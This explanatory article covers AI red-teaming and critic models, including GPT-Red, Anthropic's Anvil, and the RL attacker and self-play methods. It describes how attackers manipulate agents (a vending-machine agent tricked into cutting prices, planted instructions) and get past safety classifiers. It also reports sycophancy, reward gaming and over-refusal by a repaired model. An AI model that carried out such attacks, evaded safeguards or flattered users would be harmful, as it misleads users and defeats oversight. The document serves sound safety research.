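# Using adversarially trained AI models to red-team other models and their reasoning

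## What is a model trained to find faults?

Some AI models are trained to find faults in other models. Most are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. Their training rewards them for exposing weaknesses, for example by writing a question that makes a chatbot give out private data or by pointing out a mistake in a computer program that another model has written. AI companies use them because people test and check too slowly to keep up with the systems the companies build. The practice takes its name, red teaming, and much of its thinking from the military and computer security.

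### From war games to chatbots

A red team is a group of people or, more recently, AI models that tries to make a system fail so that its owners can fix the weaknesses. The term dates to the early 1960s in the United States, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the armed forces in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, also used the idea outside military simulations, setting up a red team and a blue team to explore which contractor should build an experimental aircraft.

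So almost from the start, the term covered both imitating an opponent to try to win and looking for faults in a plan or judgement that people already hold. Israel created a unit for the second kind of work after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when an attack nearly caught the country unprepared despite ample evidence that it was coming. The unit's duty was always to argue for a contrary reading of intelligence and foreign policy reports.

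Computer security mainly adopted the first activity. Hackers try to break into a network with the owner's permission and then report how they did it. WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) gives the definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: a red team is a group with authority to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems. The practice is fairly mature in that field, and the term has a clear meaning. Its meaning in AI is less clear, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

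At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of visitors tried to get eight language models to produce bad outputs, such as a wrong answer to a maths problem stated with confidence, or a (fake) credit card number the model was supposed to keep secret. They only had to type messages to the models, not break into any system. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* reports that some experts consider this more like stress-testing software than carrying out a cyberattack, and points out that it leaves out other dangers, such as theft of the model or tampering with its training data.

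Other sources use the term more broadly. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) applies it to any methodical search for a new system's risks, by people or AI models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) returns to the old, wide sense and treats red teaming as critical thinking about whether a proposed solution will work. In that sense, a model that finds a flaw in an argument is red teaming as much as a model that tricks a chatbot.

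### Attackers and critics

An attacker is a model that writes inputs meant to make another model misbehave. The model or system under attack is the target. One target was a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as setting prices and placing orders. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's attacker, also called GPT‑Red, got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

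A critic reads an existing piece of work, such as an answer, program, argument or plan, and reports its faults. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the task is to summarise the setting of a story about a king. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critic should point out that it fails to mention that the setting is a video game.

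An attacker produces an event that anyone can observe, such as the price dropping to 50 cents, while a critic makes a claim that can be false. Someone who has read neither the story nor the summary closely has to check that claim before acting on it. This makes invented faults a more pressing worry with critics than with attackers, although people can also disagree about an attack's result, such as whether a chatbot's reply was offensive. A critic can establish that an answer the system has already given is wrong, but only an attacker gives much idea of what the system might do when someone sets out to mislead it.

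Neither job strictly requires special training. A company can take a general-purpose model, hand it instructions and tools, and tell it to attack or to criticise; such a model is a prompted red-teamer. An adversarially trained model is an attacker or critic whose own training rewarded it for finding faults. (Engineers sometimes use the same words for the target, once it has practised against attacks. The sense that matters here is the fault-finder's.)

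### How training produces a fault-finder

A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast body of text. It can then write nearly anything, including good criticism, but has no particular tendency to criticise. Fine-tuning is further training that gives it that tendency. In the simplest version, people collect examples of the behaviour they want, which for a critic would be answers paired with sound criticisms. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make text like the examples more likely. The model learns to imitate the examples, so the range of its criticism depends on what they contain.

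Reinforcement learning does not need such examples. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. If an attacker gets a reward of 1 when the target fails and 0 when it doesn't, its average reward is the share of its attacks that succeed, and training pushes that share up. The main attraction of the method is that nobody needs to know in advance what a good attack looks like.

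The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. If one trick works, the easiest way for the model to score highly is to repeat it. OpenAI observed in 2024 that automated red-teamers tend either to recycle known strategies or to produce novel attacks that fail, so its researchers added a reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones. Self-play also addresses this problem by training an attacker and a defender against each other at the same time, so a trick stops earning a high score once the defender has learned to resist it.

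For many tasks, such as judging whether a criticism of an essay is fair, no program can compute a score, so developers use human preferences instead. People rank several outputs for the same task, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Developers then train the first model by reinforcement learning with the predicted ranking as its reward, which takes far less human labor than asking a person every time. Companies have trained their chatbots in the same way. The method depends on how well people rank the outputs. Saunders and colleagues warn that when evaluators do not check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed.

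That warning is one reason to want critics, since a critic could point the evaluator to the flaw. But it applies to critics too, because a hurried reader may give a high ranking to a criticism that sounds expert but is wrong.

### The loop

Attackers and critics follow the same cycle of proposal, test and judgment. An attacker proposes an input, and the target model responds to it. A critic proposes a criticism, and someone compares it with the text. A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded or the criticism is right. The judge may be a person, another model or a few lines of code. For example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) mentions a short program that checks whether a reply contains a social security number.

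The ruling can then serve as a reward that trains the fault-finder to find faults better. It can also lead to a fix for the system under test, which might be a corrected program, a new safeguard, or a batch of successful attacks to include in the target's next round of training. In the vending machine case, the attacker tried its messages on a simulated copy of the agent and revised them based on the copy's responses before approaching the real agent. OpenAI later disclosed the weaknesses, and work on new safeguards began.

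The training depends heavily on the judge. If the judge accepts invented faults, it rewards the critic for inventing more. If it overlooks harm, the attacker is trained as if a successful attack had failed, and the developers never hear about it. Perez and colleagues saw both problems in the automatic classifiers they used as judges. They suggest that developers can lower the threshold for "harmful" so that the classifiers miss less, though this leaves more false alarms for people or further classifiers to sort out.

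### Counting successes and mistakes

The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate, which means little unless the reader knows what is being counted. Suppose an attacker faces 100 scenarios, gets 100 attempts at each, and succeeds once in every scenario. Its success rate is 100% if we count scenarios but 1% if we count attempts.

Published figures measure success both per scenario and per attempt. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios in one test against an older model, GPT-5.1, and that only 0.05% of its attempts with one class of attack succeeded against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures differ in target, class of attack and unit, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much safer the newer model is.

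Even when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, an attacker who makes many attempts can have a good chance of succeeding at least once. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.05% and 2,000 attempts, that chance is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker that adjusts after each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts, and a target with no weakness in some area will withstand any number of attempts there. Still, when an attacker needs to succeed only once, the rate per scenario, meaning the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, is usually more informative than the rate per attempt.

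Evaluating a critic requires a different pair of numbers, precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the critic reports. If a program contains ten bugs and a critic reports twelve, of which six are real, the critic's precision is 6/12, or 50%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. The six false reports are false alarms, and the four bugs it did not report are missed faults.

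A critic can raise its recall by reporting more, but this often lowers its precision. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that longer critiques of computer code tend to cover more of the real problems but are also more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In software for a medical device, an hour lost on a false alarm matters little compared with a missed bug. But a reviewer who gets forty reports a day, most of them wrong, will soon stop reading them.

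Recall and precision each have a weakness. Calculating recall requires knowing how many faults there were to find, and nobody knows that for real work. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this partly by paying programmers to plant bugs. Precision depends on the material as well as on the critic. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are faulty, it objects correctly to 450 and wrongly to 50, a precision of 90%. If only ten are faulty, the same critic objects correctly to 9 and wrongly to 99, a precision of about 8%. A good score on a test full of planted bugs therefore may not carry over to work that is mostly sound.

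### From 2022 to 2026

The field is young. In February 2022, Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, had one language model write test questions for another and collected tens of thousands of offensive replies. That June, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models to criticise summaries. In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used human preferences to train a critic of computer code. The large in-house systems appeared in 2026. In July, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, which it had trained on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs (post-training follows a model's initial training on text). In October, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that an automated red-teaming system at the company had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons in one test of the company's safeguards. By November, Skye and Eam (2026) had written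 *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, which was inspired by Anvil, a system in which Anthropic's model Claude searches for ways past the safeguards of the company's models and designs better ones.

### The argument and the doubts

One reason to train models to find faults is that human red-teaming takes time and, according to OpenAI, cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety that training requires. Models also increasingly produce work that even experts struggle to assess. A model that points out faults can help people check this work, because confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a person who would never have spotted a bug in code but may well be able to verify it once a model has pointed to the line.

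However, critic models also report faults that don't exist, and McAleese and colleagues caution that an invented bug can lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Models that learned from similar text may also share blind spots, so the attacker, target and judge could all miss the same failure. Finally, CSET notes that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe or secure, though people are tempted to conclude that a model has no faults when a search finds none.

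## Why not simply ask an ordinary assistant to be critical?

Anyone can ask a chatbot for harsh criticism, while training a specialized attacker can take an enormous amount of computing power, as it did for GPT-Red. Developers who train one anyway believe that ordinary assistants have learned to agree with people, and that instructions are not enough to undo the habit. There is good evidence that assistants have this habit, but it is much less clear that overcoming it takes special training, since Anthropic built one of the strongest attackers of 2026 out of its general-purpose Claude models.

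### How approval becomes agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It follows fairly directly from training on human preferences. When people compare two answers, some favour the one that takes their side. The reward model learns this preference along with more sensible ones, and reinforcement learning can then exaggerate it.

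Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. A reward model typically turns this preference into a difference in score equal to the logarithm of the odds, here ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Developers commonly train the model to maximise its score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model. The optimal result multiplies the original odds of giving the agreeable answer over the other by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in score. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4, so a model that used to give the agreeable answer half the time would now give it 88% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

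In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that raters in the comparison data they examined were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The researchers also asked five assistants to comment on texts such as arguments and poems. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it, even though the text was the same. This is a serious defect in a reviewer because authors usually like their own work.

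The problem became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the usual evaluations and user trials had looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

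Later that year, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and giving advice about a quarrel is quite different from checking a proof, so the 50% figure can't be used to predict how a current model would review code. The finding about participants' ratings is more lasting, because training on such ratings would push any model toward sycophancy.

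Companies also have a commercial incentive to make assistants agreeable. Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) point out in *Antagonistic AI* that companies want people to use their products as much as possible, and that comfort and quick gratification bring people back. They add that preference training usually depends on how a user feels about a response in the moment, which may favour the most comfortable answer over the one that helps most in the long run.

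### A reviewer who rarely objects

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how agreeable models are as judges. The models judged whether feedback on 366 high-school-level Python programs was valid. They accepted about 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Suppose the judge reviews 1,000 outputs, half of them wrong, and catches 25% of the wrong ones, which is a generous assumption. It approves 480 of the correct outputs and 375 of the wrong ones. Its approval therefore lowers the chance that an output is wrong only from 50% to 44%.

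High overall accuracy can hide this defect when most of the work is sound. If only 100 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same judge gives the right verdict on 889 of them, even though it approves 75 of the 100 wrong ones. That is fewer than the 900 it would get right by approving everything unread.

The judge rarely objects, but its objections are more reliable than its approvals. In the first example it rejects 145 outputs, of which 125 really are wrong, a precision of 86%. Jain and colleagues used this asymmetry by asking several models and letting a minority of them veto an output, which worked better than a majority vote. This method doesn't require training a special critic, but at least a few of the models must notice the fault.

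These judges may not have been sycophantic in the strict sense, since no user was there hoping for praise. A judge may pass a wrong output because its training has made it reluctant to object or because it can't tell that the output is wrong, and the share of faults it rejects doesn't distinguish between the two. An instruction that gives permission to object may be enough for a reluctant judge, but a judge that can't see the fault needs more ability, better tools or more time.

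### The case for disagreeable machines

One response to overly agreeable models is to build disagreeable ones. Cai and colleagues use the term "antagonistic AI" for systems that oppose, criticise, interrupt or are rude to their users in the hope of doing them good. They developed the idea by experimenting with prompts and running a two-hour workshop with 17 participants. The participants listed how current AI systems behave and what the opposite behaviours would be, then designed imaginary products around those opposites. One team came up with Tough Love, which would give brutally honest feedback at work. Another proposed smart glasses that would criticise the wearer's clothes, language and posture.

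Cai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of antagonism: adversarial, in which the system plays against the user in a zero-sum game; argumentative, in which it opposes the user's beliefs or ideas; and personal, in which it attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character. Only argumentative antagonism is close to what a critic does. Their design space also covers the system's purpose, the number of people and AI agents involved, the setup of the interaction, the medium (text, sound or touch), how the hostility rises and falls over time, the tone, and techniques ranging from plain disagreement to intimidation and humiliation. Many of the benefits they hope for, such as resilience, catharsis and entertainment, have nothing to do with whether a piece of work is correct.

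They set three conditions for building such systems responsibly: consent, context and framing. Users must opt in after a thorough briefing and be able to stop at any moment, and agreeing to harsh criticism of their ideas does not mean agreeing to attacks on their identity. Context matters because the same harshness can help one person and hurt another, or help a person one day and hurt them the next. Framing means explaining what the system is for and how it behaves, sometimes by giving it a role to play. It also helps readers use a critic's output, because if they know the system objects to everything by design, they will look at its reasons instead of treating the mere fact of an objection as information.

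The evidence that any of this works is thin, as Cai and colleagues admit; they did not set out to run rigorous tests, but they do report some interesting anecdotes. One of them found that a prompt called Debbie Downer, which made a model harshly criticise any idea, improved their brainstorming so much that they kept using it. The three also gave GPT-4 a full draft of the paper and told it to be as antagonistic as possible. Its output included two criticisms: that they had not taken the ethics seriously enough, and that they had little empirical evidence of benefits. They were defensive at first, but then revised the paper. Both criticisms seem fair, so a one-line instruction to a general model produced useful criticism, at least of a paper whose weaknesses were fairly easy to see.

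In a similar experiment that went badly, one of the researchers got the reply "quitting smoking is a stupid idea" from Llama-2, a model from Meta. The reply had the tone of a critic, but it criticized a sound decision.

The main objection to antagonism as a remedy is that being disagreeable doesn't make a model skilled at finding faults. A courteous model can point out a subtle gap in a proof that a rude one misses. Cai and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they define antagonistic AI by how it relates to people and explicitly exclude systems that are adversarial only in their technical workings. The confusion arises when someone takes a harsher tone as a sign of a better review.

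Jain and colleagues' judge objects to at most 25% of wrong outputs and about 4% of correct ones. If an instruction to be harsh raised these figures to 60% and 50%, the judge would catch more than twice as many faults. But if half of all outputs were wrong, the share of its objections that were right would fall from 86% to 55%, barely above the 50% it would get by objecting at random. The instruction would mostly have made the judge object more often, whether or not the output was wrong. A more skilful judge would object to more of the wrong outputs without objecting to many more of the correct ones.

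None of this proves that skill has to come from training. An instruction can make a model's criticism better as well as ruder, for instance by telling the model to run the program before commenting on it. A judge that is reluctant to criticize could also improve just by changing its manner.

### Trained and prompted attackers

The most direct comparison of a trained attacker with a prompted one comes from OpenAI, which had GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 each try to make a coding agent leak sensitive data. The agent ran on a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI tested both attackers on ten scenarios it had held out of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 and used fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

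Ten scenarios is a small sample. If the two attackers got different results in only three of them, GPT-Red would win all three by chance one time in eight even if the two were equally good. The test also favored GPT-Red, because its training consisted of this general kind of attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. A win supports the claim that practice at a task makes a model better at that task in new settings, but it gives little reason to expect GPT-Red to beat GPT-5.5 at finding an error in a business plan.

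Anthropic has mostly given general models better tools and better organisation rather than training them to be adversarial. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three agents that carry out parts of an alignment audit, an investigation of whether a model has goals or habits its developers would not want. One, the investigator, can chat with the target model and analyse data about it. In tests the agents uncovered hidden goals, built safety evaluations and found worrying behaviour, and Anthropic used them to help audit its Claude 4 models.

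In the hardest of these tests, researchers secretly gave the target a bad goal and the investigator had to work out what it was. A single investigator succeeded in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigators working in parallel, the success rate rose to 42%, with no further training of the model behind the agents.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, makes the same approach available to outsiders. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences of plain English. An auditor model then plays the user over many turns and invents the results of any tools that the target model tries to use. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception or sycophancy. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 of these descriptions. The judge is also a general model, so it could be lenient in the way that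 Jain and colleagues describe and overlook a fault that the auditor provoked.

These agents fall between an assistant told to be critical and a model trained to find faults. Their model has not been rewarded for finding faults, but it has tools, a procedure and the chance to try again.

### How Anvil works

Anvil takes this approach furthest. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's technical account of the system, explains that Anthropic built it on the investigator agent. Anvil starts many Claude sessions that test the target and its safeguards in parallel. These safeguards are mainly classifiers, smaller programs that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests or replies. Each session adjusts its requests to the responses it gets. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, but the system depends mainly on Claude's ability to reason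 and act over many steps.

An ordinary assistant can also reuse what it has learned. For one set of tests, Anthropic assembled a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. With the library, an evaluation took three hours instead of about a day and still ranked different versions of the safeguards in the same order. People can read and edit the library and give it to the next model, whereas GPT-Red's training stores successful habits in the model itself.

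Anthropic compared Anvil with its best earlier automated system on 124 cybersecurity tasks, with similar attack budgets. Anvil completed 118 tasks (95%), and the older system completed 75 (60%). The older system could take back part of a conversation and try again, but it lacked tools for reading the classifiers' scores and exploring complicated strategies. The comparison is therefore good evidence that tools and organisation matter, but it provides no evidence about special training, because nothing in 智东西's account or the test's design indicates that the older system was a specially trained attacker.

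Anvil also tends to break through more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. This is a considerable practical advantage, because a company with a system like Anvil can switch to a better general model and start work, whereas a company with a trained attacker must first decide whether to repeat the training. This speed may help explain how Anthropic met a goal it had only moderate confidence of reaching. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company aimed to find more ways past its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. It declared the goal met in October, nearly three months early.

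### When the assistant refuses

Calling Anvil an ordinary assistant with tools can mislead, because a member of the public who asked a commercial assistant to do the same job would usually be blocked. When Anthropic left the attacking model's safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, most of them at the first request. The safeguards are meant to do this, since a request to attack a model looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or a criminal.

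Skye and Eam ran into a milder form of the problem when they told GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model, to repair a copy of Google's Gemma model from which someone had stripped the tendency to refuse harmful requests. They left out biological and medical questions to avoid setting off safeguards, although failures in those subjects could be among the most damaging.

Within these limits the prompted agent did well. It worked for 12 hours, testing the damaged model, writing examples of better behaviour and retraining it. On questions held back for the final test, the damaged model was judged to have helped with something harmful in 470 of 663 judgements, and the repaired model in 1. The figure for Google's official version was 26. But the repaired model also refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgements, compared with none for the damaged model, which broke a limit that Skye and Eam had set in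 advance. A general model can evidently find and fix another model's faults when it has a score to work towards, though it may overcorrect in whatever way raises the score.

The refusals also complicate the comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5. A trained attacker has learned to attack without refusing. If a prompted model refuses some tasks, part of the gap between the two comes from refusals rather than ability, and a developer could close that part by removing safeguards instead of spending months on adversarial training. Either method produces a dangerous model. For this reason, OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, and a Claude model that can run Anvil without safeguards needs similar care.

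### What a fair test would need

To find out what training adds, researchers would have to train a copy of a general model to find faults, then give the original and the copy the same tools, the same permission to attack and the same budget. They would also need many more than ten scenarios, including some unlike anything in the training. They would have to report the budget both with and without the compute used for training, because an attacker that saves tokens on every attack may never save enough to offset a very large training run. A company that constantly attacks its models and uses the results to train them is much more likely to save enough than one that runs a single check before a launch.

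No published comparison comes close to this. OpenAI varied the training and Anthropic varied the tools, so a trained attacker inside a system like Anvil might still beat both. The advantage of training might also shrink as general models improve. The two kinds of model are becoming harder to distinguish, since Skye and Eam suggest rewarding general agents for success at safety tasks, which would partly train a prompted fault-finder.

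All of these tests involve attackers or agents that can try something and see what happens. A prompted attacker can recover from a poor first idea because it can see from the target's response whether the idea worked. A critic reading an argument usually gets no such feedback. Special training may therefore matter more for critics than for attackers, particularly for work that no program can run or check.

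## How is a model trained to attack another model?

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tried four methods of attack on the same target, from plain prompting to reinforcement learning, so their experiment shows what training adds to an attacker. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Gopher also wrote the attacks. To judge the replies, they trained a much smaller version of Gopher to estimate the probability that a reply was offensive.

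### From prompting to training

The first method, zero-shot generation, uses neither examples nor training. The researchers gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue until they had 500,000 different questions. Most were small talk about work, family or hobbies. Even so, the judge marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

In few-shot generation, the researchers put five earlier questions in each prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. They chose a question with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's score for the reply and T, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1.

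For supervised learning, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* fine-tuned Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had worked. It made only one pass through the data, because further passes would have made the model repeat its examples. It then trained the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on the judge's score, and did this three times with a weaker restraint on the attacker each time.

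| Method | Offensive replies | Distinct three-word sequences in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong restraint | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium restraint | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak restraint | 42.3% | 23.3% |

The last column is a rough measure of variety, and it falls as the success rate rises.

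### What the attacker maximises

The restraint is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write the whole objective in a form that most later work shares:

average of r(x, y) − β × D(attacker ‖ original model)

Here x is an attack, y is the target's reply and r(x, y) is the judge's estimated probability that the reply is harmful. The first term is therefore the average harm score of the attacker's current attacks.

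D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the attacker has drifted from the model it started as. It is calculated by dividing the current probability of each attack the attacker writes by its probability under the original model, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results. An unchanged model has a divergence of zero. If the attacker now writes a question a hundred times as often as the original did, that question contributes ln 100, or about 4.6, each time it comes up. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized.

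Without a penalty, the attacker may end up writing gibberish that scores highly but that no user would ever type, and it hardly learns anything if the penalty is very large. As in the earlier calculation for sycophancy, perfect training would multiply the original odds of each attack by a factor that depends on β, here e^(r/β), where r is the attack's score. Perez and colleagues picked their few-shot examples by the same rule, with T in place of β. At β = 0.1, the odds of an attack that scores 0.9, relative to one that scores 0.1, are again multiplied by 3,000. At β = 1, they are multiplied by only 2.2.

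Perez and colleagues put a weight α on the penalty and 1 − α on the rest, which amounts to a β of roughly α/(1 − α). The strong restraint in the table used an α of 0.4, and the weak one used 0.3. Instead of the plain score, their reward was the negative logarithm of the probability that the reply was inoffensive. A reply that the judge rates 90% likely to be offensive then earns 2.3, while one it rates 99% likely earns 4.6, so the attacker still gets a much larger reward for improving an attack that already works.

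### Collapse

Under the weak restraint, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". Questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply, and the attacker kept generating slightly reworded versions of them.

An attacker learns only from the attacks it happens to write. Once it finds one that earns a high reward, it writes more like it and becomes less and less likely to find the others. The formula does not require this narrowing. If two attacks start out equally likely and earn the same score, perfect training would leave them equally likely. The success rate keeps rising as the attacks narrow, so a developer who looks only at that number will think the training is going well.

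The collapse matters mainly when a developer wants to use the attacks to repair the chatbot, since one reliable attack is enough to prove that it can fail. The developer needs varied attacks, because training the chatbot on a thousand versions of the same question mostly teaches it to handle that question.

### Rewarding variety

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first had a general model produce thousands of different goals, then trained the attacker to achieve whichever goal it received. General models are good at producing these goals, since the goals only have to differ from one another and needn't work as attacks.

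Each goal came with its own test of success. One goal was to make the target urge daily exercise when the user had asked about something else. To score an attempt, the researchers asked a model whether the reply urged daily exercise and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. Such a narrow test is easy to write for almost any goal, and an attacker can't satisfy it by repeating an attack that worked for a different goal. Each goal also came with a sample attack, usually one that didn't work, and the attacker got a higher reward if its first attempt stayed fairly close to the sample. Since the samples varied, this kept the attacks varied too.

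The attackers still reused the same few tactics across goals, so the researchers had them make several attempts at each goal, showed them their earlier attempts, and multiplied the reward for success by a reward for novelty. Novelty was 1 minus the similarity between the new attack and the most similar earlier one.

Suppose the attacker has already succeeded once and could try three more attacks. Attack A is nearly a copy of the first, attack B uses a different approach and works about half the time, and attack C is unlike anything before it but almost never works.

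| Attack | Success score | Similarity to the nearest earlier attack | Novelty | Success × novelty | Success + novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.92 |

If only success counts, A gets the highest reward. With the novelty term, B's reward is more than six times A's. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them would also put B first, but it would give the useless attack C almost as much reward as A. This illustrates why Beutel and colleagues found multiplication the most effective way to stop the attacker from raising one score at the expense of the other. They also had to penalise length, because the attacker had learned to make an attack look new by padding it with arbitrary text.

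To calculate the similarity between attacks, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. In one version they first removed the part of the embedding that reflected the goal, so that the attacker could score as novel only by changing its style or tactics. They tested the attackers on GPT-4 Turbo with 654 goals kept out of training. A diversity of 0 in the table means the attacks are all alike.

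| How the attacker was made | Success rate per attempt | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| With varied goals and sample attacks | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| With novelty over several attempts as well | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| With novelty of style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

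The varied goals and sample attacks account for much of the improvement, while lowering the success rate by only seven points. The gains from the novelty reward are less certain, because results varied so much among the three attackers trained by each method that the increase from 0.38 to 0.48 could be luck. The researchers also found that a rival method scored reasonably well for diversity even though its attacks looked nearly identical to one another when a person read them, so even the larger gains in the table may overstate the variety a person would see.

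### Making old attacks useless

Yun and colleagues change the target rather than the reward. Their attacker trains against the target for a fixed number of steps, while a program saves every attack that works. They then fine-tune the target to refuse the saved attacks, reset the attacker to its original state and begin again. The saved attacks no longer produce a reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. The easiest weaknesses disappear first, and each round starts with a harder target than the last. Without the reset, the attacker would start each new round strongly biased towards attacks that have just stopped working.

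They added this procedure to GFlowNets, a training method meant to match the ideal spread of attacks from the formula above, not just raise the average score. GFlowNets alone had still collapsed in their tests, where one attacker kept generating questions about how to find somebody's home address. With periodic retraining of the target, the attacks covered more kinds of harm.

Yun and colleagues compared the two versions by testing each attacker on the target that had trained on the other's attacks. The new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time and the old one 0.07% of the time, and the new one used 6% more computation. The gain they report, more than 400 times, is so large mainly because the old attacker's success rate is close to zero. The 31% is more informative because it means that training on the old attacker's output had left the target open to almost a third of the new attacks.

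They also fine-tuned four small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) and tested them against attacks from several methods. On average, the models withstood 40% of the attacks before this training, 91% after training on the ordinary attacker's output, and 99.7% after training on the new attacker's output. The classifier that had rewarded the attackers was also used to judge whether the models withstood the attacks, so any harm it failed to detect would be missing from both the attackers' rewards and the models' scores. A model could also reach 99.7% by refusing nearly every request.

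### Training both sides at once

Self-play removes the pause between rounds by training the attacker and the defender together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) uses a single model for both roles. The model rewrites a simple request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role it can reason privately before it writes, and the other role receives only the final text.

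Half of the design is meant to stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. Some of the simple requests are harmful and others only look harmful, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The defender gains a reward if its reply is harmless and loses the same amount if the reply is harmful. It also gains if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and loses if it does the opposite. The attacker's rewards for these outcomes are the reverse, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. The attacker can therefore win by drawing out a harmful reply or by tricking the defender into refusing a harmless request.

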